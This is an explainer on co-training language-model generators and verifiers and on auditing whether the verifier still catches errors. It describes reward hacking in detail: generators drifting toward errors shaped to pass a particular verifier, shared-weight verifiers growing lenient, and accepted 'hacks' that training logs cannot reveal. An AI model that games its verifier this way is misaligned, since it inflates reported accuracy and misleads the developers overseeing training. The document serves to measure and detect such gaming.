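# Measuring Whether a Verifier Keeps Its Advantage as Generator and Verifier Are Trained Together

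## How generators and verifiers are trained together, and why the advantage can fade

Generator–verifier co-training is a way to improve language models by training a generator and a verifier together over many rounds. The generator produces solutions to problems, and the verifier judges whether they are correct. A single model can also do both jobs, with a different prompt for each. The method is used in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, where developers more often score solutions with a fixed rule, such as a comparison with an answer key, or with a reward model (a model that outputs a score) whose weights are frozen.

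Many problems have no answer key, and a frozen reward model cannot improve while the generator does, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. *RL Tango* (2025) adds that fixed verifiers invite reward hacking, in which outputs score high but fail at the actual task. Co-training is meant to produce a verifier that keeps pace with the generator. Whether it does has to be measured, and co-training helps only while the verifier still catches the errors the generator currently makes.

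### The loop on one problem

A solver might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and 8 numbers (the multiples of 12) appear in both lists, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. A solver that doesn't subtract the overlap gets 41.

The generator samples eight solutions. Suppose three reach 33, four reach 41 because they ignore the overlap, and one reaches 35 because of an arithmetic error. The verifier reads each solution, usually writes out some reasoning, and then gives a verdict. It accepts the three correct solutions and rejects the 35 and three of the 41s, but it accepts the fourth 41 because it reads so smoothly. Each accepted solution gets a reward of 1, and each rejected one gets 0.

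Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator's weights to make high-reward solutions more probable and low-reward solutions less probable. The update needs only the scores, not an example solution to imitate. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each solution with the others sampled for the same problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every accepted solution gets +1 and every rejected one gets −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest. Because the update depends on how answers are marked, the smooth 41 gets the same +1 as the three 33s.

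Training then updates the verifier, rewarding each verdict that agrees with the label for that solution. If the labels come from an answer key, seven of the eight verdicts earn the reward and the one that accepted 41 does not, so the verifier becomes less likely to repeat that mistake. Then the generator samples again.

Real systems differ from this simple version. For instance, *RL Tango* updates the generator three times for each verifier update, and the generator is rewarded based on both the answer key and the verifier's judgments of individual steps.

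### Separate models, two roles, or a snapshot

*RL Tango* keeps two sets of weights, so an update to the generator cannot change the verifier's verdict on a given solution. The iterative procedure in *DeepSeekMath* is similar but uses a reward model instead of a verifier. The paper says the old reward model may no longer suffice for the current generator, so the procedure retrains it on new samples from the generator, with 10% of historical data mixed in.

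Other runs use the same weights for both roles, with one prompt for solving problems and another for judging solutions. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), who do this in *Soft-SVeRL*, note that it avoids running a second model during training and can be used where no stronger judge exists. Yuan and colleagues reported that in their self-rewarding runs the model's judging improved along with its instruction following. But in the self-rewarding baseline of the later *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the judge's agreement with human preferences stayed roughly flat, at 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5% after the first, second, third and fourth iterations. These figures come from a fixed test set, so they don't show how well the judge did on the generator's newest outputs.

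A frozen snapshot of the model from the previous round can also act as the judge for the current round's training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes this formally. The model from round *t* samples two responses to each prompt and scores each by its log-probability under that model, without writing a verdict. Those scores stay fixed while training produces the model for round *t* + 1, which then becomes the judge. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares the two extremes, a judge that never changes and one that changes with every update. It predicts that training will be less stable with the changing judge because each change in the generator also changes the feedback, but it offers this explanation only as a hypothesis.

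### Where the verifier's labels come from

The verifier can learn to catch only the errors that its labels mark. Labeling is simple when reference answers are available. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) labels each of the model's own solutions 1 or 0 by comparing it with a reference answer, then rewards the model for predicting that label when it acts as the verifier.

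Without an answer key, the models have to supply pseudo-labels, which are provisional correct answers. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the most frequent answer among the model's sampled solutions. The same model then acts as verifier and judges some of the solutions that reach this majority answer. The problem stays in the training data only if more than half of its verdicts are positive. For the remaining problems, the generator earns rewards for giving the majority answer, and the verifier earns them for accepting solutions that reach it and rejecting a solution that reaches the rarest answer.

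The majority answer to the divisibility problem, 41, is wrong, but the filter drops the problem because the verifier accepted only one of the four 41s. If it had accepted three, the problem would have stayed in, and training would have rewarded the generator for 41 and not for 33, and taught the verifier to accept solutions that miss the overlap. So the quality of the pseudo-labels depends on the ability they are supposed to train.

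*Soft-SVeRL* mixes the two sources for instruction following, where a checklist breaks each prompt into yes-or-no requirements. The verifier trains partly on a fixed set of items with gold labels and partly on items from the current generator's outputs. It judges each of these new items several times. Items with a high share of yes votes become positive examples, those with a low share become negative examples, and the rest are discarded. The gold items help keep the meaning of "satisfied" fixed, while the new ones expose the verifier to the generator's current failures. Voting removes items on which the verifier's verdicts are inconsistent, but an error it approves every time still becomes a positive example.

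### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the standard definition of what a verifier adds. Write *J*(*f*) for the expected utility of generator *f*, that is, the average value of its outputs by the true standard. A verifier *g* scores each output, and a weight function *w* turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Multiplying the probability of each output by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each problem again sum to one, gives a reweighted generator *f*[*w*]. The generation–verification gap is the utility after this reweighting minus the utility before:

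gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*]) − *J*(*f*)

Suppose utility is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. Weighting then removes rejected outputs and preserves the relative probabilities of accepted ones, so *J*(*f*[*w*]) is the probability that an accepted output is correct. *J*(*f*) is the probability that an output is correct before filtering. The gap is therefore the verification advantage, or how much more often accepted outputs are correct than the generator's outputs overall. In the example, three of the four accepted solutions are correct, compared with three of all eight, so the gap is 75% − 37.5% = 37.5 percentage points.

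When there are many problems, the definition computes the difference for each problem and then takes the mean, which is not the same as pooling all accepted outputs. Suppose 90% of outputs are correct on an easy problem and 10% on a hard one, and a verifier accepts everything on the easy problem and a random tenth on the hard one. When pooled, 83% of accepted outputs are correct, compared with 50% of all outputs, an apparent advantage of 33 points. But the verifier can't tell right from wrong on either problem, so the gap is zero. Zero is the figure that matters for training because GRPO only compares solutions to the same problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also averages by problem and calls the same quantity "verification gain".

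Song and colleagues show that if a round of training reproduces the reweighted outputs to within an error ε, utility rises by at least the gap minus ε. When the gap is near zero, this inequality no longer guarantees improvement, and any that still appears must come from another source, such as better adherence to the required answer format.

The gap also shrinks because a more accurate generator leaves less room for improvement. If the generator is already 99% correct, even a perfect verifier can add only one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides each problem's gap by the distance between the generator's current utility and the maximum. In the example, the relative gap is 37.5 / 62.5, or 0.6. A perfect verifier scores 1 whenever the generator's accuracy is below 100%.

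### How the advantage fades

As a generator improves, its easy mistakes disappear and subtle ones remain. Song and colleagues found that with the verifier held fixed, the gap narrows as the generator gets larger. Zhou and colleagues measured the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors of Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those of Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Their case studies suggest that this is because weak generators contradict themselves, while strong ones miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. This evidence compares different models at one point in time, with verifiers that weren't trained on the errors in question, so it shows the difficulty a verifier faces in co-training but not how fast it falls behind.

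Training also shifts the generator's errors toward those that this particular verifier tends to miss. Suppose the verifier catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 20% of missed overlaps, and wrong solutions are split evenly between the two, so that it catches 55% of them overall. If training removes nine-tenths of the slips but none of the missed overlaps, the catch rate falls to 26%, even though the verifier would still give every solution the same verdict as before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a general pattern in which strong optimization moves outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where its scores are least reliable. Selecting among outputs can have the same effect even without training. When Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments between outputs, the gain from each further round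 generally shrank, which they attributed to survivors that exploit the verifier's errors.

A missed overlap that was selected because this verifier accepts it might be obvious to a different verifier, unlike an error that is hard for every verifier to catch. Retraining the verifier on the generator's current outputs should help for the same reason, provided the labels are good. Wang and colleagues warn that the generator and evaluator can instead develop the same blind spots. Majority-vote labels seem especially vulnerable to this. Pan and colleagues describe a "consensus trap", in which rewards for agreement make the samples increasingly similar until the model confidently repeats a wrong answer and rarely produces a different one.

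**Growing leniency.** With shared weights the verdicts themselves can drift. The expected reward on a problem *x* is the sum, over possible solutions *y*, of

π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) × ρ<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *y*)

where π is the probability that the model produces the solution, ρ is the probability that it accepts the solution, and both depend on the same weights θ. With a separate verifier only π can change during the generator's update. With one model, the reward also rises if ρ goes up for the solutions it already produces. Dash and colleagues call this gradient coupling, and note that ordinary policy optimization has no reason to prefer better solutions over easier acceptance. They add a second problem, correlated priors: the solutions that come most readily to the model as generator may be the ones about which it is most overconfident as verifier. The end point is what they call always-yes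 collapse, where the verifier accepts nearly everything and the verification advantage is close to zero. A frozen snapshot blocks the drift within a round, but the next snapshot inherits whatever leniency the update left behind.

### Why a rising reward settles nothing

When the verifier's verdict is the reward, the average reward is the acceptance rate, which is the share of outputs the verifier accepts. The invented figures below start from 100 solutions to one problem and show four ways the acceptance rate could rise from 48% to 69%.

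| Case | Correct outputs | Accepted outputs (correct + wrong) | Correct among accepted | Verification advantage | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 36 + 12 = 48 | 75% | 35 points | 0.58 |
| Better generator, verifier as reliable as before | 70 | 63 + 6 = 69 | 91% | 21 points | 0.71 |
| Slightly better generator, harder errors | 50 | 45 + 24 = 69 | 65% | 15 points | 0.30 |
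| Same accuracy, errors selected for acceptance | 40 | 36 + 33 = 69 | 52% | 12 points | 0.20 |
| Same accuracy, more lenient verifier | 40 | 39 + 30 = 69 | 57% | 17 points | 0.28 |

A training log that records only rewards would look the same in all four cases in the table. The advantage falls in all four, including the case of real progress, where fewer errors are left to remove but the relative gap rises. Reward can also rise while accuracy falls, which is worse than any case in the table. Dash and colleagues saw this when they trained a shared model without safeguards. Using an answer key in the generator's reward, as *RL Tango* does, makes that part of the reward trustworthy, but it measures the generator and leaves the verifier's reliability unknown. Telling the four cases apart requires knowing which outputs are correct, and the verifier's verdicts cannot establish that.

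## Comparing the verifier on fresh and old outputs

The first step in telling these cases apart is to get gold labels for a sample of outputs. The sample should include fresh outputs, meaning those from the current generator, because these are what the verifier judges during training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatically computed rewards and found that almost all the verifier error rates they collected came from fixed sets of outputs. They recommend measuring the rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. Also measuring them on old outputs, kept from an earlier generator, helps show whether a change comes from the verifier or the generator.

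### Error rates and Youden's J

Gold labels divide a sample into correct and wrong outputs. The correct-acceptance rate (or true positive rate, TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. The false acceptance rate (or false positive rate, FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The catch rate is 1 minus the false acceptance rate. In the divisibility example, the verifier accepted all three correct solutions and one of the five wrong ones, so its correct-acceptance rate was 100%, its false acceptance rate 20% and its catch rate 80%.

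Youden's J (1950) is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct outputs minus its false acceptance rate, which gives 0.8 in the example. (It is unrelated to the utility *J*(*f*) in the definition of the generation–verification gap.) A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often has a J of 0, whether it accepts everything or flips a coin. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

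J also determines which way GRPO pushes the generator. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed that after GRPO normalizes the rewards for a problem, correct outputs average J/σ more than wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards before normalization. In the divisibility example, this difference is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, since the three correct solutions each received +1 and the five wrong ones averaged −0.6 (four received −1 and one received +1). According to their model, a positive J moves probability toward correct outputs, a negative J moves it toward wrong ones, and a J of zero leaves the generator drifting. To test this, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python programming problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. They also note that both rates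 may drift as the generator and verifier change together, so a measured J gives the direction of learning only at that moment.

Both rates are worth reporting along with J because false acceptances seem to do more damage than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, the generator scored 14.6 when most verifier errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. J also needs to be measured again on fresh outputs, because the theory assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is correct. If they depend on some feature that the generator can learn to produce, J can start high and then collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the reward wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the generator's accuracy ended at 0.6%,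 compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. If such a trigger is rare at the start, it barely affects the J measured then.

Pooling problems can inflate J just as it inflates the verification advantage. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard problem, the verifier's J is zero on each. With the two problems pooled, it accepts 91% of correct outputs and 19% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.72. So it's better to compute the rates for each problem that has both correct and wrong outputs, and then average them across problems.

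### From error rates to the verification advantage

The error rates describe the verifier's verdicts, and the verification advantage also depends on how often the generator is right. Let *p* be the generator's true accuracy. A share TPR × *p* of all outputs is correct and accepted, and a share FPR × (1 − *p*) is wrong and accepted. Together these make up the acceptance rate, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also writes it. Accuracy among accepted outputs is the correct part divided by the whole:

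accuracy among accepted = TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

The verification advantage is this value minus *p*. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the same difference "verifier gain" and tested whether it predicts real improvements. They paired 12 models as generators with the same 12 as verifiers and had each generator attempt a problem until the verifier accepted a solution, up to ten times. The formula's predictions correlated with the improvements more strongly with ten attempts than with three, as one would expect, because the formula describes the limit of unlimited retries.

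Some algebra makes the role of J clearer:

advantage = *p* × (1 − *p*) × J / acceptance rate

So the advantage has the same sign as J, and it shrinks toward zero as *p* approaches 1 even if J stays the same. Dividing the advantage by 1 − *p*, as in the relative gap that Song and colleagues compute for each problem, makes rounds with different accuracies easier to compare. The result simplifies to

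normalized advantage = 1 − FPR / acceptance rate

which is the fraction by which filtering cuts the error rate.

Two verifiers with the same J can differ a lot in normalized advantage. Suppose the generator is 80% accurate. A lenient verifier that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones has a J of 0.35 and lowers the error rate among accepted outputs by 32%. A strict verifier that accepts 40% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones has the same J but lowers the error rate by 85%, though it also rejects most correct outputs. J is more useful for GRPO updates, and normalized advantage is more useful for filtering outputs.

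### A two-round example

The figures below are invented. They describe a generator that improves over three rounds of co-training, along with the verifier that judges it in each round.

| Measured on fresh outputs | Round 0 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy *p* | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correct-acceptance rate (TPR) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| False acceptance rate (FPR) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Catch rate | 0.80 | 0.40 |
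| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Verifier accuracy | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy among accepted outputs | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Verification advantage | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Normalized advantage | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Verifier accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, hardly changes between round 0 and round 3, although the catch rate halves. Accuracy weights verdicts on correct and wrong outputs by how common those outputs are, and the share of wrong outputs falls from a half to a fifth. Accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.85 in round 0 and 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84 in round 3. A verifier that accepts everything would score 0.50 in round 0 and 0.80 in round 3, so the real verifier's lead over it shrinks from 35 points to 4.

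Accuracy among accepted outputs is misleading in a different way. It rises from 0.82 in round 0 to 0.86 in round 3, but only because the generator improved. Filtering cuts the error rate from 50% to 18% in round 0, but only from 20% to 14% in round 3.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the correct-acceptance rate and the catch rate, avoids the weighting problem, which is why Zhou and colleagues report it. In the example, it falls from 0.85 to about 0.68. Sampling equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs has the same effect, and *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) compares verifiers across rounds on samples in which half the outputs are correct. But neither method measures how useful the verifier is at the generator's actual accuracy, so evaluators still have to report *p*.

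Lu and colleagues found the same divergence in real models. Across 21 models, those better at solving problems tended to be more accurate verifiers. But they also accepted more of the wrong solutions that they or other models from the same family had written, and they did not gain more from checking their own work.

The advantage fell from 0.32 to 0.06, partly because the generator made fewer errors. If the verifier had kept its round-0 rates while accuracy rose to 0.80, the advantage would have fallen to 0.15. The further fall to 0.06 comes from worse verdicts. The normalized advantage fell from 0.64 to 0.32, but with unchanged rates it would have risen to 0.74. Its fall therefore understates how much the verdicts have worsened, because dividing by 1 − *p* removes the ceiling on the advantage but not all of its dependence on *p*.

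### Every saved verifier against every saved generator

The two columns above differ in both generator and verifier, so comparing them can't show which one caused the change. An experimenter can separate their effects by saving both models at every round, having each saved generator solve the same problems, and having each saved verifier judge all the solutions. Four rounds give a table of 16 cells. Each solution needs only one gold label however many verifiers judge it, so the number of labels grows linearly with the number of rounds, while the number of verdicts grows quadratically.

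Song and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues built tables like this, but from different models instead of successive rounds of one run. Song and colleagues found that the gap narrows with larger generators, as described earlier, and grows with a more capable verifier. Co-training is meant to improve the generator and verifier together, so these findings don't predict whether the verifier's advantage will grow or shrink.

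For rounds 0 and 3, suppose the catch rates are:

| | Round-0 outputs (old) | Round-3 outputs (fresh) |
|---|---|---|
| Round-0 verifier (old) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Round-3 verifier (new) | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Over training, the value fell by 0.40, from the top-left cell to the bottom-right one. The top row shows that changing the generator while keeping the verifier the same lowered the value by 0.50. The right-hand column shows that retraining the verifier raised the value on current outputs by 0.10, recovering a fifth of that loss.

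A test on old outputs alone would compare the two cells on the left, 0.80 and 0.90, and show an improvement. The verifier got better at catching the errors the generator used to make, but it misses 60% of the errors the generator makes now, and the missed errors are the ones that earn rewards.

In this table the order of the two steps makes no difference. Retraining the verifier first adds 0.10 on old outputs, and changing the generator then takes away 0.50. In real tables the order will usually matter. If the new verifier caught only 0.70 of the old errors, retraining would have lost 0.10 on old outputs and gained 0.10 on fresh ones, which suggests that it replaced one set of blind spots with another. All four cells are therefore worth reporting along with the split.

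The correct-acceptance rate needs its own table, because a verifier can catch more errors simply by rejecting more outputs, right or wrong. Suppose the old verifier accepts 97% of the fresh correct outputs and 70% of the fresh wrong ones. If it rejected a random tenth of the outputs it now accepts, its catch rate would rise from 0.30 to 0.37, but its J would fall from 0.27 to 0.24. The new verifier accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 60% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.35, so its higher catch rate reflects a better ability to tell right from wrong.

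If a verifier outputs a score, both rates also depend on the cut-off for acceptance. The ROC curve plots the correct-acceptance rate against the false-acceptance rate at every cut-off. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the shape of this curve determines accuracy on a problem when a system resamples until the verifier accepts, or picks the highest-scoring of several outputs. Comparing whole curves guards against mistaking a change in cut-off for a better verifier.

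Several practical details affect whether the cells are comparable:

- The problems should be outside both models' training data. Otherwise a verifier that trained on gold labels for these solutions might remember them.
- The sampling temperature, the verifier's prompt and the number of votes per verdict should stay the same across the table.
- Unreadable verdicts need a fixed rule. Zhou and colleagues count each one as half an acceptance, and a rule that counts them as rejections would inflate the catch rate.
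- Repeated verdicts on the same output are not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out, so the sample size for the catch rate is the number of wrong outputs and not the number of verdicts.

The generator also produces fewer wrong outputs as it improves. A sample of 500 outputs contains 250 wrong ones at 50% accuracy but 100 at 80%. With 100 wrong outputs, the repair of 0.10 is a net difference of ten verdicts. A catch rate of 0.40 then has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.50, even if every output comes from a different problem.

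### Harder errors, or errors shaped to pass

The loss of 0.50 shows that the old verifier now misses more of the generator's errors. It does not show whether those errors are harder for any verifier to catch, or whether training favored them because that verifier misses them.

A large loss isn't enough to show the second, since the fall from 68% to 17% that Zhou and colleagues measured involved no co-training.

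Multiplying each cell by the generator's error rate gives the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted. For the old verifier, this share rose from 10% in round 0 (20% of the 50% that were wrong) to 14% in round 3 (70% of the 20% that were wrong). If training had only turned errors that the verifier catches into correct solutions, the share could not have grown. Wrong outputs that pass must have replaced some outputs that were correct or were wrong and caught. These figures don't show whether the new errors would get past every verifier or mainly this one.

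Giving both generators the same problems ensures that a difference in the verifier's results on fresh and old outputs isn't caused by a change in the problems. Training logs are a poor source of these outputs because some methods drop problems during training. For instance, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out problems on which every output gets the same reward.

Even when the prompts are fixed, the errors can come from different problems in each round. Suppose the verifier catches 90% of errors on easy problems and 50% on hard ones. If three-quarters of the errors are on easy problems in round 0 and a tenth are in round 3, the overall catch rate falls from 80% to 54%, even though the rate for each type of problem stays the same. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between difficulty and the catch rate, so this effect may often be small.

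They did find that verifiers reject correct solutions more often on hard problems. Their case studies suggest that verifiers tend to work out their own answer for comparison and reject a correct solution when theirs is wrong. In their hard set, 39.1% of false rejections involved such a mistake. A generator that starts solving harder problems can therefore lower the verifier's correct-acceptance rate, and with it J, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

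The next step is to compute the catch rate only on problems where both generators produced at least one wrong output, giving each problem equal weight. Zhou and colleagues similarly kept only problems that each of their 15 generators got wrong at least once. The fall from 68% to 17% is from this subset, so the stronger generator failing on different problems can't explain it.

The errors on a shared problem can still differ. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer in the solutions of stronger generators. Comparing only errors with the same final answer gives a closer match. In the divisibility example, this would mean comparing the verifier's verdicts on round-0 and round-3 solutions that reach 41. If the catch rate still falls, the way the solutions are written has changed. The newer solutions could have clearer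 reasoning around the same mistake, or wording that this verifier tends to accept. The restriction also leaves out problems that only one generator got wrong, which may include the new generator's most distinctive errors.

The catch rate of a separate verifier that never supplied rewards should also fall if the errors have become harder in general, but it should fall less if they are shaped to pass the training verifier. Suppose it falls from 0.80 to 0.60 on the same outputs that took the old verifier from 0.80 to 0.30. The 0.20 that both lost is a rough estimate of the effect of difficulty, and the other 0.30 of the old verifier's drop is specific to the verifier used in training. The old verifier can't be used as the separate one because the generator trained on its rewards in the first round.

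The separate verifier should come from a different model family than the generator, because Lu and colleagues found that verification helps less as the generator's and verifier's solutions become more similar. But verifiers from different families can still miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which nine leading AI judges amounted to only about two independent votes, and another in which a generator trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the supposedly more trustworthy judge used for evaluation. Errors that fool both verifiers would lower both catch rates and look like ordinary difficulty, so the part due to shaping could be larger than 0.30.

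It could also be smaller, because the catch rate of a verifier that handles subtle errors better will fall less as errors get harder, even if none of them were shaped to fool a verifier. Choosing one with the same catch rate on old outputs reduces this problem, but two verifiers that do equally well on easy errors may still differ widely on hard ones. The separate verifier also has to stay separate, because if developers use its verdicts to choose which checkpoint to keep, they start selecting for errors it misses.

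**A control generator trained on gold rewards.** The most direct comparison is with a second generator that starts from the same weights and trains on the same problems, but gets its rewards from an answer key. Its training stops when it reaches the co-trained generator's accuracy, here 80%. Its errors are the ones that remain after a similar improvement without pressure to satisfy the verifier. If the old verifier catches 60% of them, then about 0.20 of the 0.50 loss comes from greater difficulty and the other 0.30 from training on the verifier's verdicts.

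Two generators with equal accuracy can solve different problems, so this control works best together with the restriction to problems that both got wrong. Training runs also differ by chance, and a second control run with another random seed would show by how much. An answer key is also biased, because it rewards a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it is flawed. Part of the 0.30 may also come from errors that the generator always made and never unlearned because the verifier never penalized them. The control can't separate these from errors that the generator picked up because they earned rewards.

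Dash and colleagues came close to having such a control. They did some runs with a separate language model as the verifier and a reference run with exact rule-based rewards. After 500 steps, the reference run scored 88.9% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 85.0% for the best run with a learned verifier. To match the two runs' accuracies, they would have needed an earlier checkpoint of the reference run. They used the reference run as an upper reference for the generator's score. They estimated the verifiers' error rates on outputs from the initial model, which correspond to the old-outputs column of the table. Such a control also needs gold rewards for a whole training run, which takes far more labeling than a sample from each round.

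## Gold-labelled audits and the gap between reported and true accuracy

An audit collects gold labels for a sample of the current round's outputs. It measures both the verifier's error rates and the gap between the accuracy reported in the training log and the generator's true accuracy *p*. The reported accuracy is the verifier's acceptance rate, which equals *p* only if the verifier makes no errors or its errors happen to cancel.

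### How the two kinds of error combine

Subtracting *p* from the acceptance rate, TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*), gives the gap between reported and true accuracy:

acceptance rate − *p* = FPR × (1 − *p*) − (1 − TPR) × *p*

The verifier raises the reported accuracy when it accepts wrong outputs and lowers it when it rejects correct ones. In the running example, the gap is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 in round 0 and 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 in round 3.

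The gap changed by only three points while the verifier's catch rate halved, because the gap also depends on the generator's accuracy, *p*, which rose to 80%. If the verifier had kept its round-0 error rates at that accuracy, the gap would have been 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04, and the logged accuracy would have been below the true accuracy. The change in the verifier's error rates therefore moved the gap by 12 points.

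The two kinds of error cancel when true accuracy *p* equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 75% of the answers are correct, the reported accuracy is also 75%, although 15% of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Reported accuracy is too high when true accuracy is below the cancellation point and too low when it is above. With the round-3 rates of the running example, the errors cancel at a true accuracy of 92%. If the generator reached 92%, the gap between reported and true accuracy would be zero even though the verifier still accepted 60% of the generator's errors.

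A verifier that can't tell right from wrong can also have a gap of zero. If it accepts a random 80% of the outputs of a generator that is 80% accurate, the logged accuracy is exactly right, but Youden's J is zero. Errors can also partly cancel in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language-model judge checked whether recommended titles were in a catalog. It wrongly accepted 8 titles and wrongly rejected 16, which shifted the reported rate by only 4 points. An audit should therefore report the false-accept and false-reject rates as well as the gap.

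### Why the training log is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer without gold labels cannot be sure of detecting accepted errors from the training log, for instance from the way the acceptance rate rises. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automated check supplies the reward. They call any wrong output that the verifier accepts a "hack". In the running example, the acceptance rate rises from 0.55 in round 0 (0.45 correct outputs and 0.10 hacks) to 0.88 in round 3 (0.76 correct outputs and 0.12 hacks).

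Accepted hacks earn the same reward as correct outputs, so reward rises when the verifier accepts more outputs of either kind. Accuracy falls at the same time if the share of hacks among accepted outputs grows fast enough to outweigh the gain from accepting more. Hacks also contribute to each update in proportion to that share, so a larger share tends to favor further growth.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a contextual bandit, a simplified setting in which the model chooses from a fixed list of responses to each prompt and the experimenter knows which are correct. The verifier accepted two-thirds of the responses at the start of every run. When hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, reward and accuracy rose together. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. These shares are not general thresholds, because in runs that all started at 30%, accuracy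 fell early, fell late or kept rising depending only on the features of the rejected responses.

They then took runs that started at 30% and recomputed accuracy under three assumptions about which accepted responses were correct. Accuracy rose with the acceptance rate if all of them were correct, eventually fell under the labels used to design the experiment, and rose when the labels of correct responses and hacks were swapped. All three results are consistent with the same prompts, responses, verdicts and updates, because training used only the verdicts. An alarm based on this record would therefore go off equally often whether or not there were any hacks.

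The gap can become very large. In another experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, and the model's initial training included examples of hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited accepted outputs and used the labels to lower the probability of hacks, accuracy reached 97.2% with every accepted output audited and 95.2% with a quarter audited. The researchers built this task to be easy to exploit, so the results don't show how often such large gaps occur.

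The theory assumes that the verifier and the prompts stay fixed, that the verifier accepts every correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. With no false rejections to offset the hacks, the gap equals the share of hacks. Co-training changes the verifier, so the results on how hacks grow may not apply. The argument about the record probably still applies when the models produce their own labels, because then nothing in training depends on which outputs are truly correct. Training the verifier on gold labels would add that information. Knowledge of the task can also help. Moya and colleagues rule out only a guarantee that covers every possible set of correct answers, so a monitor may still work on a particular task.

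### Correcting the acceptance rate

Once an audit has measured the error rates, rearranging the formula for the acceptance rate gives the true accuracy:

*p* = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. With the round-3 figures, the correction gives (0.88 − 0.60) / 0.35 = 0.80, which is the true accuracy.

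Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of correct outputs changes, provided the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an output is correct. If this condition holds, a developer could measure the judge's error rates in round 0 and use them to correct the acceptance rate in every later round without new labels.

Co-training breaks this condition. The round-0 rates applied to the round-3 acceptance rate give (0.88 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.97. The true accuracy is 0.80, so the correction turns an error of 8 points into one of 17. In general, the error from outdated rates is

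(*p* × change in TPR + (1 − *p*) × change in FPR) / old J

which here is (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) / 0.70 = 0.17. A verifier that has grown more lenient toward both correct and wrong outputs makes both terms positive, and dividing by J magnifies the sum.

Freezing the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the generator's errors change as well. In the earlier example, the round-0 verifier accepted 97% of the correct outputs and 70% of the wrong ones in round 3, for an overall acceptance rate of 91.6%. Correcting that figure with the round-0 rates gives an accuracy of 102%. This error is easier to notice than an estimate of 97%, which could be mistaken for success.

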